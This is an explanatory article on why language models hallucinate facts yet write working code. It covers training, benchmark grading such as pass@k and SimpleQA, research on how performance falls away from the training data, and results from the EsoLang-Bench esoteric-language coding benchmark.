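# How generative models perform far from their training data, and why coding skill and factual accuracy diverge

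## How language models are trained, and what counts as working code or a false statement

A language model is a program that takes some text and estimates how likely each possible next word is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on large language models, and people use them to write software and answer questions. A chatbot will almost always return working code when asked for a Python function that sorts a list of numbers, but it may return a made-up title when asked what a particular researcher's doctoral dissertation was called.

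In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues put the second kind of request to three chatbots for their paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), asking about the dissertation of its first author, Adam Kalai. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it to 2002. DeepSeek gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", Harvard, 2005. Meta's Llama gave "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", MIT, 2007. The real title is "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning", and Kalai wrote the thesis at Carnegie Mellon University in 2001. None of the three chatbots searched the web. All three wrong titles sound like machine-learning theses, so a reader has no reason to doubt them without looking up the real one. A plausible but false statement given as fact is usually called a hallucination.

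Newer models have since replaced those three, but some have made the same type of error. In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for, and each gave a different wrong answer, one of which was "Perfect Guard Group Buy" (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026).

### Pretraining, post-training and sampling

Developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest, they collect a very large corpus of text and code, and software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives a stretch of the corpus and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It does this by minimising the average of −log p,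 where p is the probability the model assigned to that token. This penalty is small when p is close to one and grows without limit as p approaches zero. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so a model that learns to predict the next token also learns a probability distribution over entire documents.

This procedure does not mark sentences as true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the model is trained only on examples of fluent language, with none labelled "invalid". The model is trained in the same way on a sorting routine that appears in thousands of files and a birthday that appears in one obituary, but a recurring rule is much easier to learn than a singleton fact, which appears exactly once in the training data.

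A pretrained model continues text, but it does not dependably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training is meant to make it do both. Developers train the model further on example dialogues, then on human judgements about which of two answers is better, and then on rewards. In this last stage, the model attempts a task, each attempt receives a score, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more frequent. The scores may come from people, from other models, or from a checker, which is anything outside the model that tests an output, such as an interpreter that runs the code, a set of unit tests, a proof checker or a search of sources. A reward that a checker computes is called a verifiable reward. Programmers had written interpreters and unit tests long before language models existed, so checkers for code were already available. A library catalogue can also check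 whether a dissertation title is real, but developers have to connect it to the training process first.

A trained model produces text by sampling. It computes probabilities for the next token, and the software draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws less likely tokens. At the lowest setting, the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same answer each time. At higher settings the answers vary, so a single answer may not show how often the model is right. In a coding agent, the model can also edit files, run programs, receive the error messages and revise its work over many steps.

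### Distance from the training data

A model's training distribution is the mix of text, code and tasks it was trained on, including how often each kind appears. An input is in-distribution if the training data contain many inputs like it, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they contain few or none. The difference is a matter of degree, and most requests fall somewhere between sorting a list in Python, which is common in training data, and sorting one in a programming language invented last week. The distribution's support is the set of all inputs that have any chance of appearing in training, however small, so an input can be inside the support and still be so rare that the model has had almost no practice with it.

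*Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more exact definition, in which an input is out-of-distribution (OOD) for a training stage if its probability under that stage's distribution falls below some threshold. Because someone has to choose the threshold, being OOD is a matter of degree even under this formal definition. Defining OOD separately for each stage also helps explain some failures. For example, a coding request in an odd format may be ordinary for the pretraining corpus but unlike any of the example dialogues used in post-training. If the model fails on such a request, it has failed to follow an instruction, and more programming knowledge would not help.

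On this account, measuring distance from the training data means counting examples, which requires access to the data. Kalai and colleagues suggest that training data may seldom contain the riddle that asks whether a pound of lead is heavier than a pound of feathers. But the riddle circulates in so many near-identical versions that one could as easily guess it is common, and for most commercial models nobody outside the company can check. Wang and colleagues classify data as fully observable when a representative sample exists, partially observable when only summary statistics or an unrepresentative subset is available, or not observable at all. Pretraining data for proprietary models usually fall into the last two groups.

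Disclosure rules still leave outsiders knowing little about what is in training data. California and the European Union require frontier developers to publish summaries of their training datasets, but *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) argues that the practices and standards behind the datasets stay hidden. A summary can show that a corpus includes code, but not how many files it has in a rare programming language or whether it contains a particular obituary. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores thirteen developers on what they disclose, found training data still opaque. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, which let anyone download some of their models, all scored in the bottom half. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases supplies the account of its data that the Open Source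 Initiative's definition asks for, though it also describes a Swiss public consortium that released its model's data along with the weights and training code.

Researchers who study commercial models mostly use proxies for distance from the training data, such as how much public code exists in a language, or they write new test problems by hand, hoping that the corpus contains no copies. Neither method measures the distance, and a hand-written problem can still resemble many published ones.

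### How tests grade code

The standard method goes back to Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), who released HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 Python problems, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They wrote the problems by hand because their models had trained on a large part of GitHub, the main public store of code, which already contains solutions to many existing exercises. Each problem supplies the first line of a function and a short description of what it should do, and the model writes the rest. In one problem, the function must return the sum of all odd elements in even positions of a list, so [5, 8, 7, 1] should give 12. The completed function is then run against unit tests that the model has not seen, 7.7 per problem on average. The tests run in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty or malicious code can do no harm.

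A function counts as correct only if it passes every test, with no partial credit. Chen and colleagues chose testing over comparing the model's code with a reference solution because many different programs do the same job, and two programs can look almost alike but behave differently. However, a function that contains mistakes can still pass if the tests don't catch them. To catch more of these functions, a later version of the benchmark, HumanEval+, adds about 764 test cases to each problem, according to *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026).

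Because sampling varies, evaluators usually report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. They draw n attempts at a problem, where n is at least k, count the number c that pass, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n are all failures. The benchmark's score is the average over its problems. Suppose 3 of 10 attempts at a problem pass. Then pass@1 is 0.3, and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. A tempting shortcut, 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵, gives 0.83, and Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased.

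The meaning of a pass@k score depends on k. Pass@1 is relevant to a user who takes the first program offered. Pass@100 is relevant to a user who can generate a hundred programs and has a checker to pick out a working one, which is rarely realistic without a good test suite. Similarly, a hundred candidate titles for a dissertation would be useless without a catalogue to check them against.

### How tests grade factual answers

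A factual answer can't be run and tested like code, so the evaluator needs to know the correct answer beforehand. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a widely used benchmark of 4,326 short questions, each with one undisputed answer that should not change over time. One person wrote each question and answer with a supporting web page, a second person answered it independently, and Wei and colleagues kept the question only if the two answers agreed. They still estimate that about 3% of the benchmark is faulty, mostly because questions are ambiguous or reputable sources contradict each other.

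Another language model compares each response with the reference answer and grades it as correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, if the question is which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, "Wout Weghorst" is correct. "Wout Weghorst and I think van Dijk scored, but I am not totally sure" is incorrect because it contradicts the reference answer, even though it is hedged. "I don't know" counts as not attempted, and this kind of response is generally called abstention.

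Numerical answers are hard to grade on a three-grade scheme. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a revision of the benchmark, lists approximate answers to numerical questions among the cases where automatic grades often disagreed. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 6,000 questions from the testing company Artificial Analysis, added a fourth grade. The table shows how the grading works on a question that asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place.

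| Grade | Meaning | Example response |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Matches or fully contains the reference answer | 24.8 |
| Partially correct | Accurate, but at the wrong level of detail | 25 |
| Incorrect | Contradicts the reference answer | 28.0 |
| Not attempted | Gives no answer, or states a lack of knowledge | "I'm not certain of the exact value" |

To turn grades into a score, an evaluator must decide whether to penalise a wrong answer more than an abstention. That decision affects whether a model scores higher by guessing or by abstaining when it is unsure. This issue rarely arises in tests of code, since most have no separate grade for a model that declines to write the program.

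### Lacking a skill, lacking a fact, and not recognising the lack

Wrong answers can have different causes, which people who complain of hallucination often confuse. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The word was in the question, so the model lacked a skill rather than a fact, partly because it receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its working before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly answered 1.

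A model cannot work out the title of Kalai's dissertation, because nothing about his name or field determines the words he chose. It must either retain the title from training or look it up. The remedy for an error is a fair guide to whether the model lacks a skill or a fact. Practice, longer working or a tool such as a calculator can supply a skill, but a missing fact can only come from a source that contains it.

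A model can fail to recognise what it lacks, a separate failure that can accompany either of the others. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. Giving a date without knowing it was a more serious fault than not knowing it. Wang and colleagues call such errors silent failures because the output is as fluent as a correct answer would be. A model that knows more is not automatically better at recognising the limits of its knowledge. In OpenAI's example, a small model that knows no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, while a model that knows some must judge whether it knows enough to answer.

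Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A perfectly calibrated model is correct on 75% of the answers it gives with 75% confidence. Wei and colleagues measured confidence in two ways, by asking the model to state a percentage and by asking the same question 100 times and counting how often the most common answer appeared. A model that is right one time in five and reports 20% confidence is well calibrated, even though it is inaccurate and not very informative.

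All three failures also occur in programming. Software engineering, one of the six domains in the AA-Omniscience benchmark, includes questions such as which type of error JavaScript throws when a program tries to delete a certain kind of property. A model can get this fact wrong as confidently as it gets a thesis title wrong. The distinction between code and facts therefore depends on whether a model can work out the answer from rules or has to recall it, and on whether a checker is available to catch mistakes the model did not recognise, rather than on the subject.

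### Contradicting the prompt and contradicting the world

Older research on automatic summaries classified errors by how they relate to the source text. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) gives an example in which the source dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary dates it to 2021. This is an intrinsic hallucination because the summary contradicts the source. The survey defines an extrinsic hallucination as a statement that the source neither supports nor contradicts, and such a statement may well be true.

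The meaning of "extrinsic" has shifted with chatbots. Kalai and colleagues use it for output that contradicts the training data or external reality, which covers the dissertation titles, and count the miscounted letters as intrinsic. *HalluLens* (2025) defines extrinsic hallucination by the training data alone, so an answer that was right when the data was collected but has since gone out of date is a factual error, not a hallucination. The distinction is reasonable, since a model cannot learn from text written after its training. But outsiders can seldom apply it to a commercial model with secret training data, because they can compare its answers only with the prompt and the world.

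Intrinsic errors are easier to catch because the evidence is in the prompt. In code, a function that sorts in descending order when the user asked for ascending order contradicts the prompt, while a call to a nonexistent library function contradicts facts outside the prompt. Running suitable tests exposes both kinds of error.

This raises three questions. Why does a model's performance fall as tasks become less like its training data, and how steeply? Why does the same training leave a model better at code than at isolated facts, and is that still true of the newest models? And why do a single model's results differ between benchmarks that test short answers, working programs, and whole jobs of the kind an employer would pay for?

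## How performance falls as tasks move away from the training data

Spam filters are a standard example in research on how classifiers handle unfamiliar data. A company trains a filter on its current users' mail, then installs it for a new user who receives different mail. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) proved an upper limit on how often such a filter will be wrong for the new user.

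### A limit on the error

The theorem concerns rules that give each input one of two labels, such as spam or not spam. Call the old data the source, S, and the new data the target, T. The source error ε_S(h) is the share of source inputs that a rule h labels wrongly, and ε_T(h) is the same share for the target. For every rule h that the learner could have chosen,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

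The distance d(S, T) is based on how often two rules give different labels to the same example. For any pair of rules available to the learner, this frequency may differ between the source and the target. The distance is twice the largest such difference, so it lies between 0 and 2. The term λ is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single rule can achieve.

To prove the bound, let h* be the best joint rule. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. By the definition of distance, they disagree on the target at most ½ d more often than on the source. On the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound. For example, if a filter errs on 2% of the old mail, the distance d is 0.1 and λ is 3%, the filter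 will err on at most 10% of the new user's mail.

An engineer can estimate the distance without spam labels by training another classifier to tell old mail from new. The more easily it separates them, the larger the distance. Estimating λ is harder because it requires the right labels for the new mail. If two users receive identical mail but disagree about which newsletters are spam, the distance is zero, but a filter that is perfect for one user still makes errors for the other. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) constructs a similar case for models that learn their own description of the inputs. The old and new data look alike in that description and the source error is small, yet the target error is large. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) makes the more general point that bringing the data closer together may not be enough when no rule has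 a low error on both the old and new data.

A large distance does not prove that a model will fail. If a classifier built from the available rules can separate old and new inputs perfectly, ½ d reaches 1 and the theorem is consistent with any error rate, including zero. Python and an unfamiliar programming language are easy to tell apart, so the theorem is of little use in the cases that interest users of coding models. It also covers two-way labels, not programs or paragraphs, and nobody can use it to calculate how many coding problems a chatbot will get wrong. It is more useful as a warning to experimenters that performance on new data depends on distance, on how well the model learned the old data, and on whether one rule works for both.

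### Changed frequencies and unseen inputs

In a density shift, all the new inputs could have appeared in training, but their frequencies change. A model trained mostly on Python, with a little Fortran, undergoes a density shift when its users mostly write Fortran. In a support shift, the new inputs could not have appeared in training, such as programs in a language invented afterwards. Collecting more data from the same source will eventually yield examples of rare inputs, but never of inputs that the source cannot produce.

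Telling the two apart requires full knowledge of the training data. Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026) obtained this in *Beyond the Training Distribution* by generating every program in a very small language. Each program takes a number x and applies at most six operators, chosen from addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, sine, cosine, exponential, logarithm and square root. After removing duplicates and programs with too few valid outputs, they had about 7 million programs. They then trained small language models from scratch to take 1,000 pairs of inputs and outputs and write a program that reproduces all of them.

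Voigt and colleagues measured the distance between two programs in two ways. To compare behaviour, they ran both programs on the same grid of inputs, rescaled the outputs so that only the shape of the curve counted, and compared the curves. To compare structure, they broke each program's syntax tree into small pieces and compared which pieces the programs contained. The programs x and x + x are identical by the first measure, since both produce a straight line, but differ by the second.

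The experiment on density shifts used three training sets of a million programs. Programs in one set were spread evenly over the range of behaviours, those in another were spread evenly over the range of structures, and those in a "diverse" set varied in both. Any program in the language could be drawn for any set, so only the frequencies differed. The table gives each model's pass@1 on unseen programs sampled in each of the three ways.

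| Training set | Tested on diverse programs | Tested on varied behaviours | Tested on varied structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied behaviours | 9.9% | 30.5% | 10.6% |
| Varied structures | 15.5% | 13.2% | 18.4% |
| Diverse | 19.3% | 18.9% | 19.5% |

The model trained on varied behaviours had the highest single score, on the test that matched its training, but fell to about 10% on the other two tests. The diverse model scored about 19% on all three, which was more than a third lower than that highest score. Voigt and colleagues present the rise from 10% to 19% as the benefit of diverse data, though the gain over the model trained on varied structures is much smaller.

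In the support-shift tests, the models trained only on programs inside a boundary enclosing the 80% nearest the centre of the program space. When the boundary separated familiar behaviours from unfamiliar ones, pass@1 was 13.1% on both sides, so the models produced unfamiliar curves as reliably as familiar ones. When it separated familiar structures from unfamiliar ones, pass@1 fell from 18.8% inside to 13.0% outside, a relative drop of just over 30%. With ten attempts per problem, the relative drop was still 27%.

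Voigt and colleagues think their models mostly interpolate, building answers from training examples close to the problem. When they tested a model outside its training distribution, the programs it got right were on average closer to a training example than the ones it got wrong. For the diverse model on diverse tests, almost every problem had a close training example, and successes and failures were about equally close. Distance may not fully explain the failures, since a program with an unusual structure might also be harder to work out from its outputs.

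Larger models did better, but each time training compute grew by a given factor, pass@1 rose by about the same number of points. If ten times the original compute adds three points, adding six takes a hundred times the original compute. The performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar structures widened as the models grew. However, the largest of these models had only eight layers, and none of them wrote out intermediate steps before answering.

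### Imitating the steps

Many current models write out intermediate steps, which is called chain-of-thought. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested whether these steps carry over to new tasks. Their test environment, DataAlchemy, uses strings of four letters and two operations. One operation moves every letter thirteen places along the alphabet, which would turn APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the last letter to the front, which would turn APPLE into EAPPL. Each problem requires two operations in a row, and the model writes the intermediate string and then the answer. The models were tiny versions of GPT-2, an early language model, trained from scratch on only these problems.

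When the test used the same pair of operations as the training data, the model was right every time. Zhao and colleagues then trained a model on three of the four possible pairs and tested it on the remaining one, the alphabet move done twice. Each move shifts letters by thirteen places, so doing it twice gives back the original string. The model got 0.01% of these problems right. It always wrote the intermediate string correctly but then almost always gave a wrong answer, apparently because it followed the most similar pair from its training, which has a different second operation.

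The reverse also happened when a model trained on the two operations in one order was tested on the opposite order. Its answers were all correct, because the order doesn't affect the final result, but its intermediate strings were all wrong. The written steps didn't show how reliable the answer was in either case.

Changes in length were just as damaging. A model trained on four-letter strings got no three-letter or five-letter strings right, and tended to add or remove letters so that its written reasoning was the usual length. Models trained on two-step problems failed on one-step and three-step problems. Changes in format, especially noise inserted into the prompt, also hurt performance, but mainly when they affected the string or the names of the operations.

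Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought is pattern matching limited by the training distribution. Their experiments support this for their own models, but the training data contained very little variety. Training only on four-letter strings gives a model no evidence that length can change. Further training on a very small sample of the unfamiliar operations, a share of 0.00015, was also generally enough to repair the failures. Zhao and colleagues fairly call such repairs a patch, but a lasting inability would not have disappeared so quickly.

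### Longer problems

Length generalisation, the ability to solve longer problems than those in training, is hard partly because each extra step is another chance to make a mistake. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes 20 steps without a mistake 82% of the time and 40 steps only 67% of the time.

In *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026) found that this accounts for only part of the difficulty. They trained small models from scratch to find shortest paths on grid maps with some roads blocked. The models first saw random walks on all the maps, which taught them which points were neighbours. They then saw shortest paths on only one map. Given a start and an end, a model had to write the route as a series of compass directions, without intermediate steps.

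The best model succeeded more than 90% of the time on maps for which its training data included no shortest paths, as long as the paths were no longer than those in training. The training data did include random walks on these maps, so they were not completely new to the model, but it had clearly learned a method that it could use on other maps. On longer paths, success fell to 77% for lengths of 21 to 30 and 53% for lengths of 31 to 40.

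Tong and colleagues then cut each long path into two parts short enough to fall within the training range. For paths of length 31 to 40, the model solved both parts separately 80% of the time. But when it did, it solved the whole path only 59% of the time. A failure to keep applying the same method over a longer path, which Tong and colleagues call recursive instability, therefore explains more of the decline than mistakes on the parts do.

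They tried several remedies on the longer paths:

- **Slightly longer examples.** Adding paths of length 32 or 34, about 1% of the training data, raised success at length 30 to nearly 90%. Shorter paths helped little even at 12% of the data, and paths of length 80 made performance worse.
- **Reinforcement learning.** Rewarding the model for each correct shortest path made training more stable, but never beat the best model trained on worked examples.
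- **More attempts.** Sampling ten routes and keeping the shortest raised success, but it still declined with length at much the same rate.

The successful remedy put length 30 inside the training range, so it avoided the need for length generalisation and did not produce it.

Large pretrained models have shown the same pattern. In *Lost in Aggregation* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 solved 96% of mazes on a 3×3 grid but only 6% on a 10×10 grid, though most of its individual moves were still legal. GPT-4o gave the right general heading 76% of the time at a grid size where it solved no mazes. As in the shortest-path study, the models could do parts of the task but could not combine them into a full solution.

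Writing out the steps can help. *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which also used planning problems on maps, found that problems with longer solutions remained difficult, but written reasoning improved accuracy on them considerably. Writing out the steps can also introduce errors. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested leading reasoning models on a benchmark of mathematics problems that a program can make steadily harder, and their accuracy fell to near zero on the hardest versions. The models sometimes reached the correct solution early, abandoned it while checking their work, and then made further mistakes that built on that error.

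### Shortcuts and varied training data

A model can also fail because it has learned a shortcut, a rule that gives the right answers on the training data but not in general. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) studies when models learn a shortcut and when they learn the intended rule. The models see a pattern such as "dog cat cat" and must then complete a second one, "pen cup", in the same way. The answer is "cup", because the last word repeats the middle one. If the first pattern were "dog cat dog", the answer would be "pen". The experiments used arbitrary tokens instead of words.

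In some of the training sets, each token appeared in only one role, so a model could memorise the tokens and ignore the pattern. Models trained on these sets scored almost perfectly on ordinary tests, whatever their vocabulary size. When Li and Webb swapped the roles of the tokens, models with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed, while models with a much larger vocabulary still answered correctly.

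Li and Webb also altered the models' internal activity that represented one pattern so that it represented the other, and measured how often the answer changed to match, which they call the flip rate. A high flip rate is evidence that the model represents the pattern separately from the particular tokens and uses it to answer. The flip rate was 0% with a vocabulary of 50 tokens, 5% with 100 and close to 100% with 500 or more. With 100 tokens, increasing the number of patterns from two to ten raised the flip rate from 5% to 95%. A much simpler type of network, without the attention mechanism that language models rely on, also reached 100%. Variety in the data therefore mattered more than the design of the network, although models trained on data with little variety also developed the general rule if trained for long enough.

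These results help explain why the shortest-path models transferred their method to new maps while the DataAlchemy models transferred almost nothing. The shortest-path models were trained on a very large number of different start and end points. Tong and colleagues found that varying the questions helped more than varying the answers. With a small training budget, training on one solution to each of many questions gave 94% success on new maps, compared with 82% for fewer questions with 32 solutions each.

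Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a pretrained model that anyone can download, showed a similar effect when trained on about 1,000 examples of word problems about gains. Its accuracy rose from 70% to 82% when the examples covered as many combinations of arithmetic operations as possible, but only to 72% when the same number of examples included ten solutions per problem.

### Small changes to easy problems

A reader cannot always see how far a task is from the training data. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, gave models a short puzzle: Alice has N brothers and M sisters, so how many sisters does Alice's brother have? The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. They changed only the numbers, which were all seven or less, and asked each version at least 30 times.

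GPT-4 solved the puzzle almost every time with one pair of numbers and almost never with another. Rewording the instructions did not remove these swings. The models could do the separate parts of the puzzle, and models that had failed the original did well when asked how many girls there were in total, which has the same answer. Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that the models did not recognise the versions as the same problem. Certain numbers may have appeared more often in similar puzzles in the training data, or a shortcut may have worked for some numbers by chance. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

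Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out a month after the puzzle became public, solved it almost perfectly but did badly on a close variant that was not yet public. Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that the original puzzle had entered the model's training data. To test this, they trained a small Llama model on examples of the puzzle, and it showed the same pattern. Leaked problems can therefore produce this pattern, but a month is a short time for a new puzzle to reach a model's training data.

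Models that reason at length did better on average, but the accuracy of many still varied widely between versions of a puzzle. DeepSeek-R1 scored 97% on MATH-500, a set of much harder mathematics problems, but 59% on a version of the puzzle about friends. A smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs scored 94% and 0.3% on the same two tests. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini varied little and averaged above 70% across three versions. They may have learned a more general method or seen similar puzzles in training. The study used only a few variations of closely related puzzles, which Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge as its main limitation.

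### Unfamiliar images

Distance from the training data is easier to see in models that accept images. *On the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization of Large Multimodal Models*, by Zhang, Li and colleagues, tested 15 such models on everyday, medical and molecular images. GPT-4 classified 98% of the images correctly in a standard collection of common objects in different artistic styles. On microscope images of tissue, with two possible answers, it scored 47%, slightly below chance, while a specialist system scored 95%. Performance was better on some medical images. On a set of skin images, Gemini 1.5 scored 57%, where guessing would give 14%, although the specialist system reached 97%.

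Zhang and colleagues tried to find out which part of the process was failing. Adding background information about the medical task to the prompt helped little, and the models could answer questions about that information, so misunderstanding the task was probably not the main problem. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on the models' internal descriptions of the images. It did much better than the models, so the descriptions contained useful information. The models seemed to lack the connection between these descriptions and the names of the categories. A few labelled examples in the prompt improved their performance.

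These models are old, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models perform. The diagnosis is still useful, because a model that already extracts the right features needs much less new data than one that has to learn them.

### One unfamiliar test does not predict another

In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) examined whether a model that copes with one kind of unfamiliar data also copes with others. They trained two families of open models, OPT and OLMo2, on one collection of sentence pairs and tested them on seven others. For each pair, the model had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second.

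Better models tend to do better on everything, which would make any two tests look related. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues followed each model through training and used its score on the familiar data to predict its score on each unfamiliar test. They then checked whether beating the prediction on one test went with beating it on another. The same two tests could be positively related for one model and negatively related for another, with no clear trend by model size.

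The largest OPT model in the study, with 30 billion parameters, scored 86.0% on one unfamiliar collection and 49.7% on another, where guessing gives 50%. A single out-of-distribution score is therefore weak evidence of how robust a model is in general. The study covered one type of task and no model larger than 32 billion parameters, so the relationships may be more regular in the largest models.

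### From small models to frontier models

Most of the controlled evidence comes from small models, because researchers need to know exactly what a model was trained on. Zhao and colleagues say their principles extend to large pretrained models, but they tested only models they had trained from scratch. Li and Webb say it is unclear how their results would apply to large models with mixed data and post-training.

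Evidence from larger models generally supports this trend. Their performance also fell on longer mazes and more complex mathematics problems, and it changed with the numbers in a simple puzzle. Sun and colleagues trained pretrained Qwen models on selected mathematics problems. The models improved on harder problems of a type they had practised, such as counting rectangles in a twelve-sided figure after practising on an eight-sided one. They improved much less on problems that combined two practised skills, and little or not at all on problems that needed a new strategy. This result comes from one course of training in 2025 and does not establish a permanent limit, because AI systems have since proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades.

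The size of the decline is much less likely to carry over to larger models. Voigt and colleagues suggest that almost every benchmark problem is close to something in a training corpus as large as the internet. This would explain why large models can exceed 90% on popular coding benchmarks while the small models scored only about 13% on programs outside the boundary of their training data. If so, frontier models may have the same weakness as small ones but show it less often. This is plausible but hard to test without the training data.

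Frontier models also have advantages that several of these experiments deliberately excluded. They can write out intermediate steps, and coding agents can run a program and correct it. Developers can also add examples of a failure to the next round of training, and the small-model results suggest that a few examples may be enough to fix it. A published weakness may therefore disappear from newer models even if they are no better at handling other unfamiliar problems.

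A better test for large models would keep the problem the same and vary only the amount of relevant training data. Programming languages nearly allow this, because researchers can set the same exercise in Python and in a language that hardly anyone uses.

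## Writing code in programming languages the model has rarely seen

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) sets the same 80 programming problems in Python, JavaScript and five esoteric languages, which people invent as jokes or puzzles and almost nobody uses for work. The problems are split into four tiers of 20, from an easy tier that includes adding two integers and reversing a string to a hardest tier that includes merging two sorted lists and converting Roman numerals. Each problem has six test cases that the model never sees, and a program must produce exactly the right output on all six to solve it.

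Brainfuck has eight one-character commands that act on a row of memory cells. A Befunge-98 program is a two-dimensional grid of characters, and execution can move through it in four directions. Whitespace programs consist of spaces, tabs and line breaks. Unlambda has no variables, only functions that act on other functions. A Shakespeare program is the script of a play, in which "a cat" stands for 1 and each adjective doubles the value, so "a big big cat" is 4. All five languages have interpreters, so the hidden tests run as they do for Python.

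Sharma and Chopra chose these languages because the web contains little code in them and AI developers have no commercial reason to collect more. They first estimated that GitHub has 1,000 to 100,000 times fewer public repositories for them than for Python. A later count, in May 2026, used the topic labels that owners attach to their repositories and showed 340 to more than 60,000 times fewer, depending on the language.

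### The same task in Python and in Brainfuck

One of the easy problems is to copy a line of input to the output. The whole program is `print(input())` in Python and `,[.,]` in Brainfuck. The first comma reads a character into the current memory cell. The square brackets repeat the code between them until the current cell contains zero. Inside them, the full stop prints the character and the comma reads the next one. When the input runs out, the comma stores a zero and the loop ends.

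Adding two integers is still easy in Python:

`a, b = map(int, input().split()); print(a + b)`

Brainfuck can add one cell to another with `[-<+>]`, which subtracts one from the current cell, adds one to the cell on its left, and repeats until the current cell is empty. However, Brainfuck reads input as characters rather than numbers. The characters 5 and 7 have the codes 53 and 55, so a program that adds them directly gets 108 and prints the letter l instead of 12. A correct program must turn characters into digits, carry from one digit to the next, and turn the result back into characters. It must also handle minus signs and numbers above 255, the most a single cell can hold, because the tests include −50 plus −25 and 999 plus 1. An AI agent produced a working solution that is 24,500 characters long.

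### The first results

Sharma and Chopra gave the models 80 to 140 lines of documentation on the language with each problem, including short example programs. In both Python and JavaScript, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 xhigh (GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting) solved all 80 problems, and Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-235B solved 79. In the esoteric languages, the best score was 11.2% (nine problems), in Befunge-98, by a model that could revise its program up to five times after seeing the interpreter's output. No model solved any problem above the easy tier. Two coding agents that could run the interpreter themselves did a little better on Brainfuck. OpenAI's Codex scored 13.8% and Anthropic's Claude Code scored 12.5%.

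Two versions of the paper report almost identical scores for different models. The earlier version attributes the 11.2% to GPT-5.2 and the later one to GPT-5.4 xhigh, so it is unclear which model produced that score.

Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the average score by only 0.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Sharma and Chopra suggest that examples in a prompt mainly activate what a model learned in training and teach it little. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* reports a much larger benefit. The DeepSeek model first attempted a set of problems, and the researchers checked its solutions by hand and put the correct ones into later prompts. Accuracy rose from 16.67% to 30.82% in the language Pyth and from 51% to 65% in Minipy.

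The choice of examples may explain much of the difference. The Pyth and Minipy prompts contained problems similar to the one the model had to solve, while Sharma and Chopra used the same three simple programs for every problem in a language. The Brainfuck programs printed a greeting, copied a line and added two integers, so they were little help with sorting a list. The 0.8 points are therefore better evidence of how useful those examples were than of whether models can learn a language from a prompt.

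### Programs that do not parse and programs that compute the wrong thing

Some of the failed programs did not parse, meaning they broke the language's grammar and the interpreter rejected them before running them. Others ran but gave the wrong output. In Unlambda, 88% to 95% of programs failed to parse, depending on the model, and in Whitespace all of them did. In Brainfuck, 12% to 20% failed to parse, while 55% to 65% ran but gave the wrong output. The *EsoLang-Bench* project page gives different shares, especially for Befunge-98, where it classes 93.4% of errors as failures during the run, such as endless loops. In both sources, Unlambda programs mostly failed to parse, and Brainfuck programs mostly ran but gave the wrong output.

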